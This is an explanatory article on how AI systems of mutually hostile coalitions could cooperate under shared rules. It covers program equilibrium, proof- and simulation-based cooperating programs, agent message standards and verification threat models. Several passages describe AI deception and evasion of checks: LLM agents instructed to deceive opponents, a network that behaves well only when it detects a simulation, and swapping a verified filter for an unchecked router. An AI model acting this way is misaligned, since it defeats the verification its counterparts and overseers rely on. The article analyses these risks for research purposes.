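# Arbitration and verification between automated systems run by hostile coalitions

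## The problem of shared rules without a shared authority

Arbitration and verification between automated systems covers methods that could let two coalitions that distrust each other have their AI systems interact under common rules. A coalition here is a group of states or organisations that acts as one party and controls its own AI. Its system is the AI program, or group of programs, that acts for it, for instance by routing ships or trading electricity. No court or police force stands above both coalitions, so neither can count on an outsider to make the other keep a rule. Nobody has built a complete arrangement of this kind, but its parts exist separately in game theory, arms control, computer security and experiments with AI agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision.

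Even states close to war share sea lanes, airspace and radio frequencies, and as they hand the daily running of these to software, their programs have to deal with one another. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* describes how parties that cannot make enforceable promises miss trades that would have profited both and keep paying for arms races and other preparations against attack. Leskelä notes that standard theories of international relations trace war itself largely to this inability, since states may all prefer a settlement and still have no reliable way to bind themselves to one. However, Leskelä also points out that the ability to make binding commitments would let parties commit to threats as well as to peace.

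Within one country, contracts and courts settle most disputes of this kind. If a supplier takes the money and sends nothing, the buyer can sue, and the court can demand the supplier's records, decide who is right and send officers to seize property. Between hostile coalitions, each of these steps is in doubt. Neither side accepts the other's judges. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute between states only with their consent, and it has no officers to enforce its judgments. The records needed to settle a dispute are on the accused side's own computers, perhaps alongside military secrets. Courts are also slow, while a program may make thousands of decisions a day, so a judgment that comes three years after a disputed decision does little to change the ones made soon after it.

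### Two systems and a strait

In an invented example, coalitions A and B each run a system that routes ships through a shared strait. The rule gives each side its own time slots. A system breaks the rule by sending ships through in the other side's slots, which speeds up its own traffic and delays everyone else's. If both break the rule, the strait clogs. In the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

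| | B keeps the rule | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the rule | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A breaks the rule | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the rule, A gets 3 by breaking it and 2 by keeping it. If B breaks the rule, A gets 1 by breaking it and 0 by keeping it. A gets exactly 1 more by breaking the rule in either case, so it does not need to guess what B will do. Game theorists call an action strictly dominant when it yields more than every alternative, whatever the other players do. Breaking the rule is strictly dominant for A and, because the table is symmetric, for B too.

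So both break the rule and get 1 each, though both would have got 2 by keeping it. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. If A alone switched to keeping the rule, it would fall from 1 to 0. Mutual compliance is not an equilibrium, because either side could switch and rise from 2 to 3. This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Only the order of the payoffs matters, from best to worst: the lone breaker, two compliers, two breakers, and the lone complier.

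Current AI systems play the game much as the theory predicts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models a Prisoner's Dilemma with these same payoffs, along with three related games, and told each model to maximise its own points. In single encounters, the recent models nearly always chose the selfish action, whether or not they reasoned step by step first. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The average payoff was 0.07 on a scale from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (full cooperation).

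Developers have since released stronger models, but there is little reason to expect them to help here, because a better optimiser finds the dominant action more reliably. The instructions a system is given matter more than its skill. A coalition could tell its system to keep the rule even at a loss, and the system might well do so, but the other coalition would have no way of knowing that.

Ships pass through a strait every day, and this repetition can make it worthwhile to keep the rule. Suppose that after each day there is a probability δ of another one, and that each side keeps the rule until the other breaks it, then breaks it every day after that. Keeping the rule is worth 2/(1 − δ) in total. Breaking it today is worth 3 now and 1 on every later day, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good whenever δ is ½ or more, a condition that two neighbours who expect to share the water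 for years should easily meet.

The calculation assumes that each side always sees what the other did. If A instead notices a breach only with probability q, and otherwise blames the delay on the weather, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). If A detects one breach in four, δ must be at least 0.8, and as q approaches zero, the required δ approaches 1. False alarms also do damage, because under this strategy a single one ends cooperation permanently.

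In the repeated games that Tewolde and colleagues ran, each model saw its opponent's recent moves without error, and the average payoff rose to 0.59. It rose further, to 0.80, when the models could agree on contracts under which one player paid another according to what each had done. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that repetition and contracts each make full cooperation a possible equilibrium, provided that further rounds are likely enough in the repeated game, though universal defection remains an equilibrium too. The contracts are more instructive for hostile coalitions because the experimenters' software, which recorded every move correctly and applied every payment, served as the shared authority that A and B lack.

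### What an arrangement has to supply

To replace that authority, A and B need four things: a binding promise, evidence, a decision on disputes and a consequence.

A promise to stay in one's own slots changes nothing by itself, because breaking the rule still yields a payoff 1 higher than keeping it. A commitment is a promise the other side can rely on because breaking it is impossible or would leave the promiser worse off. Leskelä illustrates this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window. A commitment device is whatever makes the promise binding, such as a deposit, a delegate with fixed orders, or published code. Published code makes possible what game theorists call program equilibrium, where each program reads the other before acting.

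*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) uses "verification" for any method that could make one party "justifiably more confident" that another is following the agreed rules. The party that must show it kept a rule is the prover, and the party that checks is the verifier. In the strait, each coalition is both prover and verifier, so each has a reason to be careful about how intrusive a check it demands.

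Evidence rarely settles a case on its own. Suppose one of B's tankers enters the strait two minutes after B's slot has closed. B's clock shows a different time, and B says the tanker had slowed to avoid a fishing boat. Even with perfect position data, the two sides can disagree about whether this was a breach. An arbitrator authorised by both sides has to decide, whether that is a person, a panel or a program.

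The decision must then have a consequence. In the strait, a loss of more than 1 is enough to make breaking the rules unprofitable if the loss is certain. If only half of all breaches end in a ruling against the breaker, the loss has to exceed 2. The consequence can be a fine or, as the repeated game showed, the end of cooperation, but it has to take effect even if the breaker is unwilling to accept it.

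An arrangement might manage with fewer than four. Leskelä distinguishes a body that checks in advance whether parties mean their commitments from one that punishes them afterwards, and suggests that wary parties would accept the checking body more readily. It would also bring many of the same benefits, because a main purpose of punishment is to make promises credible. If A could establish beforehand that B's router will keep to its slots, there would be little left to punish. But Leskelä doubts that complex neural networks will be easy to read even for a far more capable examiner, and compares the task to predicting a salamander's next move from a snapshot of its brain. As long as such doubts remain, rulings and consequences are still needed to deal with what the advance check misses.

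### What agent message standards provide

Software companies have standardised how AI agents contact one another, and the systems of A and B could use the same standards. The main one is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025 and gave to the Linux Foundation that June. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), the first stable version appeared in March 2026, more than 150 organisations back the standard, and companies use it in finance, supply chains and mobile phones.

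*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a two-part guide for developers, describes how an exchange runs. An agent publishes a card, a file at a fixed web address that lists its skills, where to reach it and how to log in. Another agent reads the card and sends a message, which usually opens a task. The task has an identifier and moves through named states such as submitted, working, completed, failed or rejected. Its output is returned as an artifact, such as a file. Neither agent sees the other's model, memory, tools or plans. This is useful to rivals because A can ask B's router for a slot without either side exposing its software, but it also means that A learns nothing about how B's router will behave.

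The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, instead connects an AI application to tools and data sources, such as a port's database or a weather service. The MCP specification sets out principles of consent, privacy and safe tool use, but acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Under the specification, developers should treat a tool's description of its own behaviour as untrusted unless it comes from a server they already trust.

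Together, the two standards cover discovery, messages and tasks. Both leave application builders to decide whether a counterpart deserves trust, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026). A2A cards can carry a cryptographic signature, which is useful against impostors. Ghumare notes that a valid signature shows that the card is intact, but the reader must still decide whether to deal with the organisation behind the key. According to the comparison in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), neither standard includes attestation, which is signed evidence from hardware about which code is running. A well-formed message also does not show that the agent had the power to bind anyone. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that legal authority between A2A participants requires additional arrangements.

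The A2A specification doesn't define negotiation or conflict resolution, so *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), which uses A2A to carry both, has to add them. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, checked five agent standards for six functions that a self-governing group of agents would need. They found that none of the five had voting, a record of dissent or a procedure for referring a decision to human authority. Neither A2A nor MCP had a tamper-evident log, which is a record where later changes can be detected. For two hostile coalitions, the missing log is the serious gap, while the lack of voting hardly matters because their votes would always split one to one.

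The verdict on human referral is a little harsh. An A2A task can stop in a state called "authorisation required" until a person approves the next step, and agents can pass such requests up a chain. But the standard has no rule about which disputes must go to a human. Support for logs has, if anything, weakened. Kang and Diponegoro gave MCP partial credit for audit, partly because its sessions kept track of a connection. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes MCP's July 2026 release, which dropped the session identifier and made each request self-contained.

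In June 2026, Kang and Diponegoro expected that extensions to A2A might narrow the gap considerably within six to twelve months. A standard format for accusations and rulings would help A and B, but it would not make either of them obey a ruling. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) lists four pillars of a safe open network: message protocols, registration and discovery, the vetting of resources, and governance. Of these, A and B so far have most of the first.

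### What each side may try

Security engineers start a design with a threat model, a list of what an opponent might do. Here the opponent is the other coalition, which is well funded and patient and controls its own computers and staff. It may cheat, use the verification process to spy, or make false accusations.

Cheating can be subtle. B might show A's inspectors one routing program and run another, or follow the rule except on the day it matters most. Scher, who writes about verifying a ban on certain AI research, plans for states that are highly competent at security and may run data centres the inspectors don't know about. Some violations also leave little evidence. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two prominent language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight top-end AI chips to develop, and knows of no method that could reliably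 find every cluster of that size. Inspectors can see ships more easily than chips, but the orders a router receives are no easier to see.

Inspection also exposes B to spying. An inspector who reads B's routing code to confirm that it respects the slots may also learn which cargoes B puts first and when its naval supply ships sail. One remedy in Scher's catalogue is an automated reviewer that examines everything and reports only whether it found a breach. Scher notes that this is difficult because outsiders must be sure that the review takes place every time and that nobody has tricked the AI that carries it out.

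A false accusation can win A an undeserved penalty payment or give it an excuse for a breach of its own. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for open registries of agents' identities and reputations on blockchains, shows how cheap accusations become when nothing ties them to facts. Xiong and colleagues studied its use on three blockchains up to May 2026 and found that anyone could fabricate or destroy an agent's reputation at a median cost of between about a quarter of a cent and five and a half cents. They flagged between 59 and 91 per cent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as part of coordinated groups of fake identities. Fake identities would trouble A and B less, because they would know each other and could keep strangers out. But the registries' records also seldom referred to an interaction that a third party could check, and A and B would face that problem in any arrangement.

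A defence against one of these dangers can make another worse. Closer inspection catches more cheating but also exposes more secrets, and strict secrecy can prevent an innocent party from clearing itself. If A accuses B of jumping a slot, B may refuse to open its router's log because the log also shows where its warships were that night. A cannot tell whether B is refusing for that reason or to hide a violation.

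## Programs that read each other before acting

In the strait, neither coalition can react to the other's choice, so breaking the rule always yields 1 more. That changes if each coalition leaves the decision to a program and each program can read the other's source code before it acts. If A replaces a rule-keeping program with a rule-breaking one, B's program will read the replacement and can break the rule in return, in which case A gets 1 instead of 3. Researchers have studied programs of this kind since the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in a 2004 paper.

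### The program game and two folk theorems

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, define the game as follows. Start with an ordinary game between A and B, with a set of actions (here, keep or break the rule) and payoffs u_A and u_B. Let Σ be the set of permitted programs, and let run(π, ρ) be the action that program π takes when it receives the source code of program ρ. If A submits π and B submits ρ, A's payoff is

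U_A(π, ρ) = u_A(run(π, ρ), run(ρ, π)),

and B's payoff U_B has the same form. A pair (π\*, ρ\*) is a program equilibrium if U_A(π\*, ρ\*) ≥ U_A(π, ρ\*) for every π in Σ, and U_B(π\*, ρ\*) ≥ U_B(π\*, ρ) for every ρ in Σ. Neither side gains by replacing its own program while the other's stays as it is.

The definition assumes that any two permitted programs stop and return an action when run against each other, and that Σ includes the programs that ignore their input. Two programs that always break the rule are therefore still an equilibrium, even though reading code makes better outcomes possible.

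In game theory, a folk theorem describes all the payoffs an equilibrium can sustain. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) restates the one Tennenholtz proved in 2004, that a program equilibrium can achieve a set of payoffs exactly when they are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of strategies produces them, where each player may randomise independently. They are individually rational if each player gets at least its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can.

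In the strait, keeping the rule lowers the keeper's payoff by 1 and raises the other side's by 2. If A keeps it with probability a and B with probability b, A's expected payoff is 1 − a + 2b and B's is 1 − b + 2a. If B always breaks the rule, A can still get 1 by breaking it too, so B can't hold A below 1. The same is true for B. The theorem therefore covers every feasible pair of payoffs in which both sides get at least 1. These include 2 each but also unequal deals, so the two sides still have to agree on which deal their programs will enforce. For example, if A always keeps the rule and B keeps it three times in five, A gets 1.2 and B gets 2.4. A still has no reason to change its program if B's would respond by always breaking the rule.

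Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a similar theorem in 2010 for commitment devices in general, which can be legal contracts or price guarantees as well as software. They showed that conditional commitments can sustain every feasible and individually rational outcome of a two-player game. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares the assumptions behind the two results. Tennenholtz's programs may draw random numbers while they run, whereas the 2010 devices are deterministic and their designers randomise when choosing among them. The 2010 model also lets each designer decide whether to reveal its device.

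That freedom makes the 2010 model a better fit for hostile coalitions, since nobody can force them to publish anything. If B keeps its router's code secret, A's program can treat B as a rule-breaker. B then gets at most 1, so it has a reason to publish.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest program that sustains 2 each is called CliqueBot. It keeps the rule if the opponent's source code matches its own character for character, and breaks the rule otherwise. When A and B both submit CliqueBot, both get 2. If B submits anything else, A's copy breaks the rule and B gets 1 at best, so B has no reason to switch.

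If one of B's programmers adds a comment to the file, such as the date of the last review, the two texts no longer match. The computer skips comments, so B's program still behaves exactly as before, but both programs now break the rule and each side drops from 2 to 1. Renaming a variable has the same effect. A cleverer comparison could ignore comments and names, but no general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike, so some harmless differences would still end cooperation.

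This makes CliqueBot nearly useless between strangers on an open network. It works better for two coalitions that negotiate for months, because they can agree on a single file and both install it. But each then needs the other's consent for every bug fix, and if one installs an urgent security patch without the other, their programs stop cooperating.

### Cooperating on finding a proof

DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", looks at what the opponent's code does instead of how it is written. It works in three steps:

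1. It reads the opponent's source code.
2. It goes through every possible text of up to k characters, looking for a valid proof that the opponent will keep the rule against it.
3. If it finds one, it keeps the rule. If it reaches the limit without finding one, it breaks the rule.

If the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DupocBot, because it keeps the rule only after proving that the opponent will too.

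Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require A to prove that B proves that A proves, and so on without end. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95 per cent expected the search for a proof to run out and the programs to defect.

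The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove the conditional "if statement S has a proof, then S is true". Löb's theorem says the system can then prove S itself. Let S be "both programs keep the rule". If S has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and keep the rule, which makes S true. Anyone can establish this conditional by reading the code. So by Löb's theorem S has a proof, the programs find it, and they cooperate.

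The proof uses a sentence, Ψ, that refers to itself: "If Ψ has a proof, both programs keep the rule."

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The programs can then prove what Ψ says, and they can also prove that Ψ has a proof. Put together, these give a proof that both keep the rule.
2. Once the programs have a proof that both keep the rule, both do keep it.
3. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs keep the rule. But this is exactly what Ψ says, so the reasoning so far is a proof of Ψ.
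4. Since Ψ has a proof, both programs keep the rule.

The self-reference replaces the endless chain of proofs about proofs. The search stops at k characters, so the full argument also has to account for proof lengths and holds only for large k.

The same logic leads two copies of CupodBot, a program that looks friendlier, to defect against each other. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect, and each copy finds such a proof about the other. Critch and colleagues conclude that an institution about to open its inner workings to another should first switch from CupodBot's policy to DupocBot's. They also sketch how two human institutions could use the result by inspecting each other's policies and staff, then signing a statement that each will cooperate once it knows the other will. The statement includes no penalties and only gives the institutions the knowledge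 that their existing policies require.

DupocBot still works if the other program has added comments, new variable names or even a different programming language, so A and B could each write and maintain their own router. However, the time needed to search through all texts for a proof grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that the search ends almost at once if the program tries the right proof first. A and B could therefore each attach a proof to their program, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

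Arguments like these are easy to get wrong by hand. Duclaux and colleagues rewrote the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The Lean version is about 159,000 lines long, and AI agents wrote most of it over roughly two months. It confirms that DupocBot cooperates with itself. It also settles a question left open in 2022 by showing that, for every value of k, DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates. Finally, it corrects an error. Critch and colleagues expected one program to cooperate with unconditional cooperators, but that program defects against everyone when k is large.

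Duclaux and colleagues decided 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem about how long it takes to prove that a search will fail. This could matter in practice if B's router looks for grounds to break the rule and keeps the rule if it finds none. A's program would then have to prove that B's search will fail, and that proof may be longer than k allows. As a result, A could break the rule against a router that would have kept it.

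### Cooperating after a simulation

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a third kind of program in 2019, which runs the opponent's code instead of proving things about it. With a small probability ε, it keeps the rule straight away. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the simulated opponent's move.

Suppose A submits this program and B's program keeps the rule with probability p. A's program then keeps it with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. In the strait, B's expected payoff is

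1 − p + 2[ε + (1 − ε)p] = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

B's payoff rises with p whenever ε is below one half. With ε = 0.1, B gets 1.2 by never keeping the rule, 1.6 by keeping it half the time and 2 by always keeping it. With ε = 0.6, A's program forgives so much that B gets 2.2 by never keeping the rule, more than it would get by always keeping it.

When both sides submit this program, A's simulates B's, which simulates A's, and so on. At each layer, the program has a probability ε of keeping the rule without simulating anything, which ends the chain. The probability of exactly n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿε, and the average number is (1 − ε)/ε. For ε = 0.1, the average is 9, and the chance of needing more than 50 is below half a per cent. The innermost program keeps the rule, the one above copies it, and so on up to the top, so both sides keep the rule every time.

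Unlike DupocBot, the program loses a little against an opponent that always breaks the rule, getting 1 − ε instead of 1. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chains longer. At ε = 0.01, the program loses only 0.01 per encounter, but it needs 99 simulations on average when it plays another program of the same kind.

Cooper and colleagues see two main advantages in simulation. It treats programs the same if they behave the same, and it works on code that nobody can interpret. They investigate whether it can reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. Oesterheld's original program can't, partly because it fails when there are three or more players. If each program simulates two others, the number of simulations can grow faster than chains end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), the full version of the paper, gives an upper bound on the probability that the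 process ever ends, which is one in nine for ε = 0.1.

The improved program first draws random numbers to fix its position in an imaginary repeated game. If it is at the first step, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the players at every earlier step, giving them the remaining random numbers so that they take up those earlier positions. The process ends because the number of earlier steps is finite. Many of the simulations are duplicates, and the program has to store their results, because otherwise its expected running time is infinite when ε is small.

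If all the programs use the same public random numbers, this method can sustain every feasible outcome that gives each player strictly more than its minimax payoff. With separate random numbers, it can't always do so. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates who have 30 gold pieces and can take 10 each. A pirate who grabs more gets 14, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. The threat works only if the other two react together. When the programs use separate random numbers, the grab may appear in one program's simulations but not in another's, and Cooper and colleagues prove that programs relying on simulation alone can't sustain the even split.

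This problem does not arise in the strait, because keeping the rule lowers a side's own payoff by 1 and raises the other side's by 2, whatever the other side does. Cooper and colleagues show that when effects add up in this way, simulation works without shared random numbers. A and B could therefore sustain any division that leaves both with more than 1.

When one side has to move first, simulating the other side once may not be enough to keep it honest. In another of their examples, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Money sent doubles to $6, and player 2 can return $4 or keep everything. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2 once and sends the money if the simulated player is fair. If player 2 cheats with probability q, its expected payoff is (1 − q)(2 + 4q). At q = ¼ this is $2.25, more than the $2 it gets by always being honest. If player 1 runs two independent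 simulations and sends the money only when both are fair, player 2's expected payoff is (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never more than $2. A coalition that has to pay for fuel before delivery is in player 1's position, and a second simulation would remove the supplier's incentive to cheat.

### When each side sees only part of the program

Coalitions are unlikely to show each other everything. Duclaux and colleagues therefore model partial transparency, in which a program receives, instead of its opponent's code, a set of probabilities about which program it is facing. A program with caution level α = 0.8 cooperates if there is at least an 80 per cent probability that the opponent is one it would cooperate with. The transparency level t measures how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity the information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

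They tested this on eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, the two unconditional programs and several that use simulation, in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Under full transparency, full cooperation and full defection were equilibria, along with a mixture in which both sides cooperated 11 times in 18. To see which equilibrium a population would reach, they let programs with above-average payoffs spread. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. DupocBot was the only program that both players used in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

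They then lowered the transparency in two ways. In one version, a program had difficulty distinguishing opponents that behaved alike, and in the other, it had difficulty distinguishing opponents with similar code. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution level α | Similar behaviour | Similar code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
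| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With α = 0.8 and confusion between similar behaviours, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 was mutual defection, but at t = 0.48 every simulated population reached full cooperation. These results assume that DupocBot fails to find the proofs whose length is still unknown. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

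The players in the experiment chose from eight fixed programs, and none could write a new one designed to pass for DupocBot, so the result does not establish that A and B need to show each other only about half of what they have. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each side can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but takes whatever action that side chooses, the outcomes of the program game are exactly those of the original game (leaving aside players who choose their programs at random). In the strait, this means that both sides break the rule. A could read 99 per cent of B's router and gain nothing if the hidden 1 per cent controls whether ships enter A's slots.

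### Language models as authors and readers

For a long time, programs were poor at reading each other. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 open tournament where arbitrary programs received each other's source code, the top three entries ignored the code and played at random. Language models can do better because they can read code that follows no agreed format.

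Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked language models to predict from the code whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, predicted 87.6 per cent of them correctly, and 84.2 per cent when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Programs that use random numbers were harder to predict. Newer models would presumably score higher, but the test was easier than the task A and B would face, because nobody had written these programs to deceive a reader.

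In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each program played ten rounds and could read its opponent's code as it ran. The agents then saw the results and each other's code and wrote new programs, for ten versions in all. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player.

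The deceptive agents tried more often to exploit their opponents and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency, but they did not substantially outscore the others. Selfish and deceptive agents took moderate advantage of the cooperative ones. In simulated populations where successful types spread, the selfish agents took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were both stable.

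Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner overstate the results somewhat by calling them approximate program equilibria. The population test compares only three sets of instructions, so it can't show that no other program would have done better. The programs inspected their opponents' code mostly in the first version. After that, the agents relied on the history of play, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple strategies that answer each move in kind. Some of the cooperation probably came from repeated play rather than from reading code.

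The study left out formal proofs. Less than a year later, AI agents wrote most of the Lean proofs for Duclaux and colleagues, so the work of proving things about short programs is no longer much of an obstacle.

Glass has each player submit a strategy in plain English instead of code, and a language model applies it. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum equally or takes it all, and its strategy may depend on the text of the recipient's strategy. In a tournament of nine strategies, the winner shares with exactly those strategies that would share with it. The strategy that always shares came eighth, and the one that always takes everything came last. When two other language models applied the same nine strategies, their decisions matched the original model's in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases.

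Plain English suits rules that are hard to write as code, but the tournament also revealed two difficulties. When the winning strategy meets a copy of itself, the rule "share if the other would share" is satisfied whether both share or both take. The model chose sharing, though nothing in the text required it. A and B would have to trust an interpreter to make such choices. The second difficulty arose between two strategies that both reward cooperators and punish cheats. One also punished anyone who was generous to cheats, while the other punished anyone who would take from the unconditionally generous. Each therefore treated the other as an offender, and they took from each other every time. Two coalitions could publish honest, cooperative programs and still come into conflict over how to treat a third party.

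### From short programs to neural networks

CliqueBot and DupocBot are a few lines long, but a real shipping router might contain a neural network with billions of numerical weights. A could read every weight and still have no proof that the network will never send a ship through A's slots. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about the output of a large network may be difficult or impossible. DupocBot would find no proof and break the rule, so two honest neural routers might get 1 each.

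Relaxing the demand for certainty helps only a little, because the program still needs a proof about probabilities. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that requires proof that the opponent will cooperate with probability at least q, and then cooperates with probability q. When two copies meet, both cooperate at least 2q − 1 of the time, or 90 per cent for q = 0.95. Duclaux and colleagues hope that research into the internal workings of networks will eventually give programs something to reason about, but say that much remains to be done.

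Simulation needs no proof, since A only has to run B's network. But B would have to hand over the whole router, including whatever it reveals about B's priorities, and A could then search it for weaknesses. Simulation would also miss rare violations. If B's router breaks the rule on one day in a thousand, a simulation of 100 days will show no violation about nine times in ten. Duclaux and colleagues also note that testing deters cheating only if a program can't distinguish the test from real operation. B's network might recognise a simulation, for example because the weather data are out of date, and behave well only there.

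A better design gives the final decision to a short program instead of the network. B's network could propose a schedule, and the program could then delete every entry that falls in one of A's slots. A would need to read and verify only the program, so B's network could stay secret. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, a large network similarly wrote the agents' strategy, but a short, readable program made the moves. This works for rules that a short program can check, such as time slots, but not for a duty not to delay the other side's ships unreasonably.

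Even then, A has to know that B is actually running the short program. In a program game, the submitted programs are by definition the ones that act, and in the experiments the researchers ran them. But coalitions run their own computers, so B could publish the filter, let A verify it, and then send out its ships under a router that has no filter. If A can't detect the switch, B can deviate unseen, which returns both sides to the original game.

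A's check does not have to be perfect, however. Suppose the check, which could be hardware attestation, for example, catches a switch with probability d, early enough for A's program to break the rule in return, and never raises a false alarm. If B switches, it gets 1 if caught and 3 otherwise, for an average of 3 − 2d. B gets 2 by being honest, so switching doesn't pay if A catches at least half of all attempts. But B can choose when to switch. If breaking the rule is worth g more than keeping it on a particular day, d has to be at least g/(1 + g). On a day when B badly needs to get its ships through and g is 9, A has to catch at least nine attempts in ten.

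## Agreeing on terms while each side keeps secrets

Even if A and B could each be certain that the other runs the program it has published, they would still have to choose among the many deals that programs can sustain. Each side prefers a different deal and could bind itself to a greedy split as well as an even one.

### Demands that add up to more than there is

Say the strait can take 100 ships a day, and A and B are negotiating over how many each may send. If the talks fail, A and B will fight. Each has an even chance of winning all 100 places and would lose the equivalent of 20 places by fighting, so each expects a result worth 50 − 20 = 30 places. Any split that gives both more than 30 is better for both than fighting.

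Coalition A asks for 60 of the 100 places because it carries 60 per cent of the cargo, and coalition B asks for 60 because it owns 60 per cent of the coastline. Neither claim is outrageous, but together they come to 120. If each coalition has built its demand into a program that it can't change, they fight and get 30 places each, which is less than either would have got by accepting the smaller share of a 60–40 split.

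A might still have good reason to build such a program. If B gives way with probability r, insisting on 60 brings A an average of 60r + 30(1 − r), while accepting B's terms brings 40. Insisting is better whenever r is above one third. If each side thinks the other has a one-half chance of giving way, both insist and they fight, even though each made the best choice given its mistaken belief.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows that programs that read each other can still clash. A Nash equilibrium rules out such a clash, but the paper assumes only that each side's program is the best one given its beliefs about the other's. In the paper's example, two AI assistants have to agree on one of three meeting times. The first is worth 3 to one client and 1 to the other, the second reverses these payoffs, and the third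 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different times, both clients get 0.

An assistant could insist on its client's favourite time and give way only if the other assistant's program is completely stubborn. But if each client expects the other to submit this flexible program, each does best to submit the stubborn one, so both do and the meeting never takes place.

### When one side hides its strength

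So far, both sides in the strait knew what a fight would bring. Now suppose only B knows whether its navy is strong or weak. A strong B wins 70 per cent of the time and a weak B 30 per cent. After subtracting the losses from fighting, the two sides expect the following.

| | A's payoff from fighting | B's payoff from fighting |
|---|---|---|
| B is strong | 10 | 50 |
| B is weak | 50 | 10 |

A makes a single offer, which B accepts if it is at least as good as fighting. B accepts an offer of 50 whether it is weak or strong, which leaves A with 50. Only a weak B accepts an offer of 10. That offer leaves A with 90 if B is weak and 10 if B is strong, because a strong B fights. If A thinks B is strong with probability p, the low offer gives A an expected 90 − 80p, which is more than 50 whenever p is below one half. In that case A makes the low offer, and if B turns out to be strong, they fight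 over a strait when dividing it would have left both better off.

B can't prevent this by announcing that it is strong, since a weak B would announce the same thing. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that such incentives to misrepresent strength are one reason rational states go to war.

Proof would help more than announcements, but even a strong B may refuse inspectors if they would also learn where it is vulnerable. A therefore can't be sure that a refusal means weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes such a case. Suppose B has a weak point in one of two harbours. A would gain from a surprise attack on the exposed harbour but lose more by attacking the other, so it won't attack on a guess. Inspectors who count B's warships would also see which harbour is exposed. Once A knows that B is strong, it offers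 B 50, exactly what B would get by fighting. B therefore gains nothing by proving its strength, and it suffers the damage from the surprise attack. So it keeps the inspectors out, and the two sides fight.

### Revealing a secret on conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is a commitment device that controls a side's secrets as well as its actions. Each side submits a device that can read the other's, and the devices then work as follows:

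1. Each device checks whether the other is the one they agreed on.
2. If it is, both devices disclose their side's secrets and carry out the agreed actions, which can depend on what they have just learned.
3. If it isn't, the device discloses nothing to the other side and takes the action that punishes it most.

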